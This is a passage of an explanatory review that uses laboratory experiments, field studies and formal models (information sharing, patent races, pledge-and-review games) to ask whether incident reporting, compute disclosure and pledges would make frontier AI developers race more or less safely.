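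Whether to share therefore depends on σ, the probability that the rival will share any idea it finds. Sharing pays when

σ ≥ θ / [(1 − θ + βp₁) · βp₂],

where θ is the contested part of the market (3/8), β is the cost that remains after each idea (3/4), p₁ is the manager's own chance of finding an idea and p₂ is the rival's. Ganglmair and colleagues also asked players how likely they thought the rival was to share. The table gives the σ that the formula requires beside the first mover's average answer and actual choices in the first round.

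| Chance of an idea: first mover, rival | σ needed | Average belief | First movers who shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90% | 43% | 77% | 89% |
| 50%, 90% | 56% | 62% | 81% |
| 90%, 50% | 77% | 49% | 63% |
| 50%, 50% | 100% | 56% | 59% |

Players shared more when they had more to gain, as the theory predicts, although the difference between the last two rows is not significant. They also shared more than their stated beliefs justified. In the last row, sharing makes sense only for someone certain that the rival will always share, yet 59% of first movers shared. This comparison is loose, because some individuals were more confident than the average and players earned nothing for accurate answers. Still, it suggests that some people will share information with a competitor before they have good reason to expect any in return.

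Ganglmair and colleagues conclude that a rival's expected willingness to share matters more than its ability to share. In their fullest regression, a rise of ten percentage points in the rival's chance of finding an idea made a player 3.5 points more likely to share, while a rise of ten points in the player's belief about the rival's willingness was associated with a 5.6-point increase. The second result is weaker evidence of an effect because the experimenters set the chances but not the beliefs. A player who already intends to share may assume that others do too, which would produce the same correlation even if beliefs had no effect on choices.

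Players who had met a rival who concealed an idea were 8.4 points less likely to share with a new partner. Those who had concealed an idea themselves were 26.3 points less likely, and when the regression included both experiences, only their own concealment still mattered. However, among players whose choices varied, comparing each player with their own earlier behaviour showed a drop of 21 points after a rival's concealment and 11 after their own. If developers reacted the same way, a rival caught hiding an accident could reduce reporting among companies that had nothing to do with it. This inference rests on students playing fund managers, who formed only eight independent groups, two per treatment, so the 578 first-round choices are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

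Two features of the game make sharing easier than it would be for AI developers. A good investment idea does not embarrass the person who has it, so C is zero. Players could also tell from their earnings whether a match had ended because the rival concealed an idea or had none. A developer that hears nothing from a competitor can't tell whether the competitor had no accidents or hid one, which makes it much harder to retaliate by concealing its own.

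### When keeping quiet pays

Gächter, von Krogh and Haefliger (2010), in *Initiating private-collective innovation*, tested knowledge sharing without repeated interaction. They had 228 undergraduates in St Gallen and Zurich play 16 games, each a single exchange, with no feedback until the end. In each game, a leader chooses whether to share or conceal their knowledge, and a follower then makes the same choice. Each player has 10 points and gains 20 if the other shares. A player who receives knowledge and conceals their own also gets an exclusivity bonus, a_L for the leader and a_F for the follower.

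| Leader's points, follower's points | Follower shares | Follower conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Leader shares | 30, 30 | 10, 30 + a_F |
| Leader conceals | 30 + a_L, 10 | 10, 10 |

The 16 games covered every combination of bonuses of 0, 10, 20 and 30 points. The instructions called the choices "left" and "right" and did not mention knowledge. Followers stated in advance how they would respond to each choice the leader could make.

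When the follower's bonus was zero, about 73% of followers shared after the leader had shared. A bonus of 10 cut this to between 20% and 29%, and a bonus of 30 to between 10% and 14%. Leaders anticipated this, and 84.2% of them shared when both bonuses were zero but only 17.5% when both were 30. The probability that both players shared fell by 45.9 percentage points when the follower's bonus rose from 0 to 10, and by 20 points when the leader's bonus rose by the same amount. Tempting the follower, who already had the leader's knowledge, therefore reduced mutual sharing more than tempting the leader did.

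With both bonuses at zero, this is a coordination game. Sharing costs nothing, so a selfish player is indifferent, and both mutual sharing and mutual concealment are equilibria. Gächter and colleagues show that if sharing has a cost, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which selfish players always conceal, whatever the bonuses. They set this cost at zero because they had open-source software in mind, which a programmer can post online almost for free. Admitting to an accident harms an AI developer, so incident reporting looks more like the version they did not test, and the 73% probably overstates how often developers would report.

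Some people share because they dislike coming out ahead at another's expense. Gächter and colleagues calculated that a follower with a bonus of 10 would share only if they disliked each point of advantage over the leader at least a third as much as they valued a point of their own earnings. With a bonus of 30, the threshold rises to three fifths. Using earlier estimates of how common such feelings are, they predicted that 70% of followers would share without a bonus and 40% with one. The actual share was close to 70% without a bonus but well under 40% with one. Fairness is a weak substitute for incentives here, and it may be weaker still in a company whose managers answer to investors.

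When the leader had concealed, followers still shared in 45.3% of cases, which helped the leader and neither earned nor cost them anything. Gächter and colleagues suggest that these followers wanted to increase the total payoff. A developer that would face lawsuits for sharing is unlikely to share as readily.

Open-source licences solve the problem by lowering a_F, because they restrict a recipient's right to turn shared code into a private product. An agreement on incident reports could do something similar by sharing them only with developers that also report, but it could not easily stop a developer that dropped out from using what it had already learned.

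### Why a shared body may receive few reports

Companies in several industries already send reports to a common centre instead of to each other. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn built a formal model of such a centre with two firms in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). Each firm chooses how much to spend on security, and part of that spending protects the other firm if the two share what they learn. In the simplest version, a dollar of shared spending protects the recipient as much as a dollar of its own spending.

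Suppose each firm would spend 100 on its own, and sharing gives the other firm half the value of that spending. If both share, each needs to spend only 66.7, because half of the other's 66.7 supplies the missing 33.3. The table below, calculated from the model, shows what A and B spend. Their risk of a breach is the same in every cell, so spending less is better.

| Spending by A, spending by B | B shares half | B shares nothing |
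|---|---|---|
| A shares half | 66.7, 66.7 | 100, 50 |
| A shares nothing | 50, 100 | 100, 100 |

If B shares, A does better by giving nothing, because B then pays for all of its own protection and A benefits from half of it. Mutual sharing is therefore never stable in this example. Gordon and colleagues conclude that sharing nothing is the only equilibrium when firms choose freely. Strictly, one-sided sharing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that shares alone spends 100 either way and gains nothing by stopping, but even a tiny cost of reporting removes that equilibrium.

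More reporting also does not always improve safety in the model. In the table, firms use the shared information entirely to save money. Under other assumptions about how the two kinds of spending combine, the risk of a breach can fall or rise. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, a firm facing a loss of 100 and receiving one unit of shared spending cuts its own spending from 9 to about 6.1, and its risk of a breach still falls from 10% to 7.1%. In another, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and its risk rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. Firms are better off in every case, but people outside the industry may not be, because the model leaves out their losses.

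To simplify the problem, Gordon and colleagues assume that a firm does not profit when its rival suffers a breach. They note that such profits alone would be a reason to withhold a warning. In an AI race, a rival's accident may slow that rival down, which makes L larger. But if an accident would lead governments to restrict every developer, each one gains from preventing it. The incentive to warn a rival therefore depends partly on whether an accident would harm only that rival or every developer.

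Their remedy is for the body to charge each firm for the other's actual losses and pay it a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if both firms behaved ideally. Each firm then bears the full cost of withholding a warning, and the charges and payments cancel out on average when both behave well. The body has to verify losses and know how spending affects each firm's risk. This is already difficult for stolen customer records, and nobody has a reliable formula relating spending to risk for accidents with advanced AI.

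Liu, Zafar and Au (2013), in *Rethinking FS-ISAC*, applied similar reasoning to the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the American financial sector set up in 1999 and which had over 7,000 members by June 2010. Members shared their own incidents voluntarily, and their access to services depended on the subscription they bought, so a member could pay for R, in the terms used above, without contributing anything. In their formal model, such policies lead either to free-riding or to no sharing. They propose insuring members who share against losses, along with transfers that leave every firm better off for joining.

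Liu and colleagues cite a breach that the payment processor Heartland announced in January 2009 as evidence that the centre was failing. The breach closely resembled one that the retailer TJX had reported in 2007, and both companies were members of the centre. This is an observed event, but it is a weak test of the theory because TJX's breach was already public. Heartland may have lacked the technical details, or it may not have acted on the warning. More reporting would help only if the details were missing.

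### What members of a working centre report about themselves

Sharing centres survive even though free-riding models predict very little sharing, so members must see some benefit in them. Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, in *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, surveyed all 424 members of a centre run by the Swiss government for banks, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure. Between October and December 2017, 262 of them responded, and 189 completed the questionnaire. Members are free to choose what to share and whether each warning goes to the centre's staff, to selected peers in their industry or to everyone.

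The survey measured how often members shared information and what proportion of their opportunities to share they took. Members who expected others to return the favour scored higher on both measures. Those who saw institutional barriers to sharing scored lower on both, and this was the strongest result. Members who trusted each other shared more often, and those who expected valuable information in return took a larger proportion of their opportunities, but neither group scored higher on the other measure. Reputation was not significantly related to either measure.

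These are correlations between answers to a questionnaire. Someone who shares often may come to find the procedure easy, so the barriers may be partly a result of not sharing. Mermoud and colleagues also predicted that trust would strengthen the effects of the other motives. They count the result for expected concrete rewards as support, although the coefficient had the opposite sign, meaning that this motive mattered less among people who trusted each other.

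The list of factors changed in a later version, *Three Articles on the Behavioral Economics of Security Information Sharing* (Mermoud, 2019), which names attitude, reciprocity, executional cost, reputation and trust. It reports that executional cost, roughly the effort of sharing, is associated with less sharing. Both versions report that practical arrangements matter. Neither laboratory experiment could have found this, because their subjects shared with a single click.

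Laboratory and field studies agree most closely that people share more when they expect something in return, though they agree only on the direction of this effect, not its size. Students playing fund managers shared more when they thought their rival would reciprocate, and so did security managers at real organisations. Ganglmair and colleagues cite field studies of steel mills and academic research that found the same pattern.

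There is much less evidence on whether fear of harm to reputation discourages reporting, and neither experiment included such harm. The Swiss survey asked whether members expected sharing to improve their organisation's reputation, so its null result doesn't show whether fear of embarrassment stops people from sharing. Its members were also victims of outside attackers, and they came from many industries, including banking and finance (38%), government (26%) and energy (11%). Most were not direct competitors. By contrast, an AI developer reporting an accident may be admitting its own mistake to the few companies best placed to exploit it.

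### When the report goes to a regulator

A regulator can fine developers for hiding incidents, which rivals and voluntary bodies usually cannot. Suppose it discovers one in five hidden incidents and fines the developer 100 for each. The expected fine for hiding an incident is then 20. If the fine for a self-reported incident is only 19, a developer that cares only about fines will report. The regulator learns of far more incidents, and the deterrent barely weakens because the expected fine falls only from 20 to 19. This is a formal argument with invented numbers, and reputation changes the result. If reporting also costs the developer 10 in lost business and discovery would cost it 30, the expected cost of hiding is 0.2 × (100 + 30) = 26, so the fine for reporting must be below 26 − 10 = 16.

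A duty to report can also discourage developers from looking for problems. In the first version of the example, a developer that finds an incident and reports it pays 19, and one that never checks expects to pay 20. Checking saves only 1, so a developer won't run any check that costs more than that. A lower fine for reporting encourages more checks but weakens the deterrent against unsafe work. The regulator can avoid this trade-off by requiring the checks, if it can tell whether developers have done them properly.

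Mermoud and colleagues favour voluntary sharing of security information. They cite earlier research in which legal duties to share it had disappointing results, and they warn that people forced to share may pass on irrelevant, late or false information. Their own survey does not test whether compulsion has this effect, because every respondent belonged to a voluntary centre. An experiment could test it by imposing a duty to report, letting subjects send false reports, and measuring the accuracy of reports as well as their number.

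### Does one disclosure cause the next?

AI developers sometimes publish their own incidents, and a run of such disclosures may reflect either reciprocity or fear of discovery. Suppose developer A discloses an incident and developer B discloses one two weeks later. B may be returning the favour, or it may have concluded that its own incident is now more likely to be discovered. In the regulator example, if the fine for reporting were 40, a developer with a 20% chance of discovery would stay silent, because its expected fine for silence would be only 20. If A's report leads the regulator to inspect similar systems and the chance rises to 60%, B's expected fine for silence rises to 60, and B would report at once even if it had no wish to cooperate.

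When developer A discloses an incident and developer B then discloses one of its own, researchers need to know when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer disclosed it. If B discovered its incident only after A's disclosure, that disclosure may have prompted B to search its records. If B had known for months, A's disclosure may have changed its decision, or B may just have finished its investigation that week. A legal deadline or a journalist's questions to both companies could also produce the same order. Researchers can use the dates to rule out some explanations, such as A's disclosure having led B to discover its incident, but not to determine what B would have done if A had kept quiet.

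Field data also leave out developers who stay silent. Gächter and colleagues moved to the laboratory partly because field researchers can find people who shared their knowledge but have great difficulty identifying those who decided not to. If developers disclose three incidents in a month, there may have been only those three or as many as thirty. An experimenter knows how many incidents each subject had and can randomly choose which subjects learn that a rival has reported one.

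## Would disclosing compute slow the race or speed it up?

Unlike an incident report, which reveals a developer's failure, a compute figure shows rivals its strength. A developer that has overestimated its rivals may feel less pressure to race when it sees their figures. One that thought it was comfortably ahead may discover a rival close behind and cut its safety work to stay in front. No known experiment has compared a race between AI developers with and without compute disclosure, so the evidence comes from formal models, from experiments on patents, product markets and computer security, and from a few historical races.

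The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would soon have hundreds, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when American officials learned of their mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate figures would have removed that reason to rush. But after the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, pushed the American programme forward. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use both cases to illustrate a formal model, but they picked the cases to fit the model, so the cases don't test it.

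### Three levels of information

In the model, two states, rather than companies, compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which slows it down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. If the technology works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a state minds losing.

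State i wins with probability

P = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where m is decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 2, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50.

Suppose the two states know that they are exactly level. A little more safety makes state i's technology more likely to work, which is worth P. It also lowers the chance of winning by m·P(1−P), and each unit of that chance is worth sᵢ − (1−η)sⱼ. When both choose the same safety, P is one half, and the gain and loss balance at

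s = 2/(mη).

Evenly matched rivals choose less safety as m rises and a small lead matters more. With η at 0.9, they choose full safety at m = 2, 37% at m = 6 and only 4% at m = 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases. In the unknown case, neither state knows any capability, even its own. In the private case, each knows only its own, and in the public case, each knows both. The formulas are simplest when m is infinite, so that the higher performance always wins. Safety can never exceed 1, but below that limit the states choose as follows:

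- Unknown: both choose μ/(2η).
- Private: a state with capability x chooses x/(1+η).
- Public: a leader with a capability lead of Δ chooses Δ/η, and the laggard chooses 1 − η times as much.

In the public case, the leader uses its lead to add safety until it is only just ahead. The laggard won't cut its safety further, because beyond that point it would do better to lose to a safer rival than to win with a technology so likely to fail. The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when η is 0.9.

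| What each state knows | Capabilities range from 0 to 1 | Capabilities range from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 65% | 13% |
| Both capabilities | 63% | 27% |

In the right-hand column, making capabilities public doubles the risk. When capabilities are private, only weak states cut safety, and a weak state wins only if its rival is weaker still. When capabilities are public, two strong states also cut safety if they learn that their capabilities are close. In the left-hand column, nearly every state is weak enough to cut safety anyway, so disclosure makes little difference. For disclosure to be dangerous, then, decisiveness has to be high and the range of capabilities has to be wide. Emery-Xu and colleagues state the second condition but leave it out of their summary.

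As decisiveness (m) falls, cutting corners on safety improves a state's chance of winning by less. States that know they are evenly matched quickly become safer, while states that don't know where they stand do so more slowly, because a weak one still expects to face a stronger rival. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is the safer condition once m falls below 6.

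In this model, disclosure does harm when rivals learn that they are close, not when a laggard learns how far behind it is. A wide gap makes the race safer, because the leader can take full safety precautions and still win.

Several assumptions limit how well this result applies to AI developers. Each state chooses once, all information is true, and in the main version only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas AI developers that come second still release their models. Emery-Xu and colleagues solve another version in which the loser's carelessness counts, and both states then choose less safety. If winner and loser count equally and η is 0.9, safety in the unknown case is 45% lower, unless it was already at its upper limit. Nobody has measured m for AI development, so a regulator can't use the model to determine which side of the switch the industry is on.

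### How late can a disclosure come?

Compute figures published a year late would be little help in judging the current race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine this delay with a formal model of two companies that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The companies are "pacing" if they advance together at rate g.

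Each company sees the other's progress only when a model is deployed, after a delay of L. A company that stops pacing can therefore race unseen for that long and gain a lead of L(1−g). Its rival then starts to race too, but never catches up. Both companies keep pacing if the profits from this lead, weighted by the chance that no disaster has yet occurred, are no greater than the profits from pacing forever.

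Suppose that companies discount future profits at 10% a year and that safety research advances at half their top speed. A year of full-speed development multiplies a company's profits by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 61%. The rate of disaster is constant whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research. The formula then gives these limits.

| Yearly rate of disaster when ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
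|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | No delay is short enough |
| 5% | 7.5 months |
| 10% | 19 months |
| 50% or more | Any delay |

Prompt disclosure matters when the companies see moderate danger to themselves. If they see little danger, they race however well they can observe each other, and if they see a great deal, they hold back even when they can't. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Reporting research compute might serve a similar purpose, since a company can't easily speed up without using more of it. In the model, however, rivals eventually see capability itself rather than compute.

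Faster information can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model by the same economists, in which stopping is permanent and a company learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is usually very long, racing forever is an equilibrium, because a company that stops alone would be behind for a long time before its rival noticed. Shorter delays remove that problem, but each company then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. When companies are moderately confident that their rival is the sort that would ever stop, a small improvement in transparency can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, though a larger improvement restores it. In theory, then, a slow or partial disclosure rule could do worse than none.

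### Publishing the findings instead of the figures

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a far more radical kind of openness, in which every developer immediately publishes every capability finding. In the paper's formal model, each of N developers chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A developer that does more research reaches very advanced AI sooner, which improves its chance of winning a large commercial prize. More research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every developer.

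The value of a month is how much one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative danger. This value rises as developers do more research, and they stop adding research when it reaches a certain threshold, so a higher threshold means a faster race.

When developers keep their findings private, each month that one of them saves is worth r, because profits arrive sooner, plus κ(N−1)π/N, because its chance of the prize improves. Here κ measures how much an early arrival helps and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to earn. But each developer's research accounts for only one Nth of the industry's danger. Setting the danger against the gain and multiplying by N gives the hurdle

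V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

With three developers, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month.

When developers publish everything immediately, they all work from the same frontier. One developer's research then moves both everyone's arrival date and the shared danger by 1/N as much as if all N developers had done the same. Because the two fractions cancel and nobody can get ahead, the hurdle falls to V = r, or 0.25%. A planner acting for the developers as a group would choose the same hurdle.

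| Gan's scenario with three developers | Compute spent on capability research | Months to very advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings, early arrival helps win the prize | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Private findings, prize awarded by lot | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Every finding published at once | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The first row is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario supplied the 18 months and the 75%, and Gan chose κ so that developers would race at that speed. The other rows show how much incentives could change the result if that scenario were right. A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and it depends partly on Gan leaving customer income out of the developers' objective.

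The result depends on developers publishing everything immediately. If they delay, they have a head start until they publish, and part of the contest returns. If they withhold some research, they again have a private reason to hurry. Gan also points out that foreign rivals would read the findings, a factor the model leaves out.

Disclosing compute shows rivals how many chips a developer has used but not what it has discovered, so they can't build on its discoveries and the developer keeps its lead. Gan makes a similar distinction for monitoring the compute spent on safety, which makes no finding public. In Gan's model, each developer already predicts its rivals' research shares correctly in equilibrium, so disclosing compute should have no effect, and the model can't be used to argue that disclosure would slow anyone down.

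### When subjects can see their rivals

Laboratory patent races show how hard people compete when they know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. In Kassab and Xie's experiment with head starts, 94 people in Montreal played 470 two-player races. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units of money. In each round, a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units, and both gained an extra point if both invested. Before each decision, players saw both sides' past investments, points and costs.

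In theory, players who are tied should each invest 2 in every round. Once one is at least two points behind, that player should give up and the leader should invest only 1 per round. The averages below come from long races, which began up to 16 points from the finish, and short races, which began up to 8 points away.

| Average investment per round | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
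| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

As predicted, players invested most when they were level and least when they were behind, but those behind still invested far more than expected under the theory that they would give up. Kassab and Xie's tests treat the 94 subjects as separate observations. Because subjects changed partners between races, only the eight sessions are fully independent, so the smaller differences are less certain than the reported significance levels imply.

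Earlier experiments agree only in part. According to Kassab and Xie, Zizzo (2002) tested a patent race with uncertain progress and found that leaders did not invest more than followers, and that investment did not respond to the gap between them as theory predicted. Kassab and Xie also report that in Aghion and colleagues (2018), stronger competition made level rivals invest more and laggards invest less. In an experiment by Silipo (2005), players who could choose to do joint research were more likely to cooperate if they started level, but they stopped cooperating as the finish approached. Learning that they are level might therefore help rivals agree to cooperate early in a race and make them compete harder near its end.

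None of these patent race experiments, as Kassab and Xie describe them, compared players who could see their rivals with players who could not. They show how effort varies with a known gap, but predicting the effect of disclosure also requires knowing what players would have believed without the information. Investment in a patent race also costs money but endangers nobody, so trying harder is not the same as cutting safety. The AI race experiment did include danger, and its subjects tended to respond to a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own, but it also gave every subject full information.

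In a market experiment, *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) had subjects act as competing firms and decide how much to produce. Telling firms more about their rivals' output and profits made the markets more competitive, while telling them more about demand and costs made them less so. Some subjects copied whichever firm had earned most. If all firms have the same costs and the price is above cost, the firm that produces most also earns most, so imitation raises output until profits disappear. Buyers benefit from this in an ordinary market, but if AI developers copied their most successful rival, and the published figures showed that it had used the most compute, disclosure would speed up the race.

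Publicity can weaken competition. In a laboratory market modelled on barge transport, prices rose when sellers had to post them in advance. The effect seems to depend on which behaviour people copy or punish when they see the figures. When a few AI developers are nearly level, the models and the patent-race experiments give more reason to expect disclosure to speed up the race than to slow it down. This is only a weak presumption about the direction of the effect, because no one in these experiments was choosing how safely to develop AI.

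### A public ranking of security failures

Disclosure has a better record when the published figure measures harm. In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues ran a randomised field experiment on 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. They built an index from the spam each firm's computers sent and the phishing websites it hosted. Both are signs that criminals may have taken over a firm's machines, and most of the damage falls on other people.

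Half of the firms, chosen at random, received emails in July, September and November 2017 with their own figures and their rank among similar firms. A public website showed the same information. The other half received nothing. The analysis covers the 565 treated firms that received at least one email and their 565 matched counterparts.

Treated firms cut their outgoing spam by roughly 13% on one of two measures, and those that already had a spam problem cut it by about 35%. The other spam measure showed no overall effect, and neither did the two measures of phishing sites. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that web hosts were reluctant to take down paying customers' sites. The effect on spam was clear after the first two emails, but after the third it was too small to distinguish from chance.

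They also report that treated firms improved their rank within their country. This result is hard to use because the paper describes the ranking's direction inconsistently, and under one of the two descriptions the estimate would mean that their rank worsened. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of publicity, because treated firms received both a private warning and a public listing. Some may simply have fixed a problem they hadn't known about.

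The spam ranking evidence tells us more about real companies than any of the laboratory results, but it applies poorly to compute. Firms improve their position on a spam ranking by doing less harm, whereas there is no agreement on which end of a compute ranking is better, and investors or recruits may admire the developer that uses the most. The firms ranked for spam also came from many industries and weren't racing for a single prize, so one firm's better security gave its competitors no reason to hurry.

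The trial is more relevant to publishing a measure of unsafe behaviour, such as overdue safety tests. Even for such measures, the phishing result suggests that disclosure will do little when fixing the problem means losing business.

### What a compute figure leaves out

Developers with the same amount of compute can progress at different speeds because, as Gan's model assumes, they use the same chips to serve customers, do capability research and do safety research. For example, if two developers each have 100 units of compute, one might use 50 for capability research, 5 for safety and 45 for customers, while the other uses 25 for capability research, 5 for safety and 70 for customers. In Gan's baseline, the first reaches very advanced AI in 18 months and the second in about 22.

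Even a figure for capability research alone would be only a rough guide to progress. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, and a developer with better methods can do more with less. The amount of compute used for safety also doesn't show whether the safety work is any good. In the Emery-Xu model's terms, disclosing compute moves rivals only part of the way from private to public information. A developer that sees a rival's large total may assume that the rival is racing, even if most of those chips are being used to answer customers' questions.

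Rivals would learn much more from a breakdown of compute by use than from the total. It might reassure them that a new data centre serves customers, but it could also reveal that a competitor has quietly doubled its research. The breakdown matters more than the total for calming a race, but it is also easier to falsify.

### Who receives the figures, and who checks them?

Disclosure affects rivals only if they see the figures. A regulator that keeps the figures confidential can use them to decide which developers to inspect without starting a race between companies that learn they are evenly matched. But it can't reassure companies that overestimate each other unless it publishes some summary.

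Current law leans towards confidentiality. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models it classes as posing systemic risk, but developers give regulators the detailed record of training compute on request. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold determines which developers have duties under the act, but they don't have to publish their totals.

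Under these laws, rivals learn at most that an AI model has crossed a threshold. The race models describe a different kind of disclosure, so a slowdown or acceleration after the laws took effect would be weak evidence of what full disclosure would do.

A regulator could check a reported total with simple arithmetic:

operations = chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved × seconds.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them for 100 days at 40% of that speed. The chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer reports 9 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold, the chips must have run at about 10% of their top speed or spent most of their time on something else. Chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills can all show that a reported total is too low for the equipment.

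They can't show what the chips were doing. The developer can say that most of them were serving customers. To test that claim, an inspector needs the records of individual computing jobs and some assurance that the developer hasn't altered or relabelled them. An evaluator stationed inside the company, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest for assessing capabilities, could compare those records with the work that staff were doing, but rivals reading a published report could not.

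A developer has reason to understate its compute to a regulator whose rules apply only above a compute threshold, but it may overstate it to rivals and investors in the hope of discouraging competitors. Nikita Khrushchev similarly exaggerated Soviet missile production, claiming in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States responded by building more of its own, and Khrushchev later acknowledged that he had been bluffing. If compute figures are unverified, a developer that exaggerates its own to scare off rivals might likewise cause them to speed up.

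## Would pledges, penalties or a joint pause hold?

Disclosure leaves each developer free to use what it learns as it likes. Developers could go further by promising to be careful, accepting penalties for carelessness, or agreeing to stop together when a model proves dangerous. The experimental evidence on these measures comes from public goods games, many designed with climate negotiations in mind, while predictions about AI developers come from formal models.

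### Reviewing pledges

A promise to play Safe doesn't change how selfish players act in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, but it can help in a repeated game if it leads the rival to expect Safe play. Public review might strengthen a promise if people dislike criticism.

The 2015 Paris Agreement relies partly on such review. Countries set their own targets for cutting emissions, and other countries examine their progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested the idea on 195 students in Magdeburg, in groups of five. Each student had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each, 15 red chips worth €1 each, and a separate fund, usually €19, that they could lose but not spend. Every chip a student contributed earned each group member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Each chip above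 50 cut the probability of that loss by two percentage points, so contributing all 100 chips eliminated the risk.

Above 50 chips, a red chip cost its owner €1 and brought that owner only €0.45, made up of the €0.05 return and €0.40 from two percentage points of €20. It brought the whole group €2.25. Each student earned €24 if everyone gave everything and €14.50 if nobody gave anything, but each did better by keeping their own chips.

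The students proposed a target for the group, then pledged individual amounts, then gave chips in two stages. Neither targets nor pledges were binding, and everyone saw all the figures. In three of the four treatments, students also graded each other on a scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They did so after the pledges, between the two stages of giving, or at the end.

Students proposed targets about 13 chips higher when the grading came right after the pledges or at the end. Pledges rose too, though the evidence for this is weaker. Contributions did not rise significantly in any treatment. The largest difference was between groups without grades, which gave about 58 chips on average, and groups that graded at the end, which gave about 69 (p = 0.112). That difference would cut the probability of the loss from 84% to 62%. Review therefore changed proposals and pledges more reliably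 than contributions. But with about ten groups per treatment and totals ranging from 25 to 95 chips, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on contributions, so it does not show that review is useless.

A few uncooperative members greatly reduced what their groups gave. Only one of the 11 groups that gave at least 75 chips contained anyone who gave five or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that gave 50 or fewer had 1.7 such members on average, and their other members responded by giving less in the second stage. High pledges did not prevent this, because some people pledged a lot and gave very little.

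Every group in this experiment could make pledges, so it measures the effect of grading, not pledging. *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate*, by Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel, examined commitment among unequal players. The experiment is described in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025). Groups of six played for ten rounds with a known target. In the first three rounds, the software forced three members to contribute the maximum and the other three to contribute nothing, which left those who contributed nothing richer. Without pledges, the rich members went on contributing much less than the poor. When members could announce their plans in rounds 4 and 7, groups reached the target far more often, because the rich signalled that they would make up the difference and the poor believed them. This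 is encouraging for an industry with leaders and laggards, but the known target gave those players a reason to keep their word.

### Pledges that bind

*Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) gave the review stage more power. In the experiment, 310 people in Auckland played in pairs, changing partners over 20 rounds. Each player had 12 units, and every unit contributed paid each player 0.75 units. In the ordinary version, contributions took effect at once. In the review version, they took effect only if both players accepted both pledges, and otherwise each player kept their 12 units.

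Under this rule, average contributions rose from 2.6 units in the ordinary game to 5.5, even though selfish players should pledge no more than 2. The improvement lasted all 20 rounds. In two further treatments, each player's payoff from rejecting a deal was randomly set at 6 or 18 units. Contributions averaged 3.5 when players knew these payoffs before pledging and 3.3 when they did not, although theory predicted that not knowing would raise pledges to the full 12. Players still earned about 10% more in all three review treatments than in the ordinary game.

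The review rule protects players from being the only one to contribute. It also carries out every accepted pledge automatically, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students could pledge chips and then keep them. A developer can likewise cut its safety work after its rivals have accepted its pledge. The Auckland result is therefore evidence for enforceable contracts that take effect once everyone signs, not for public promises.

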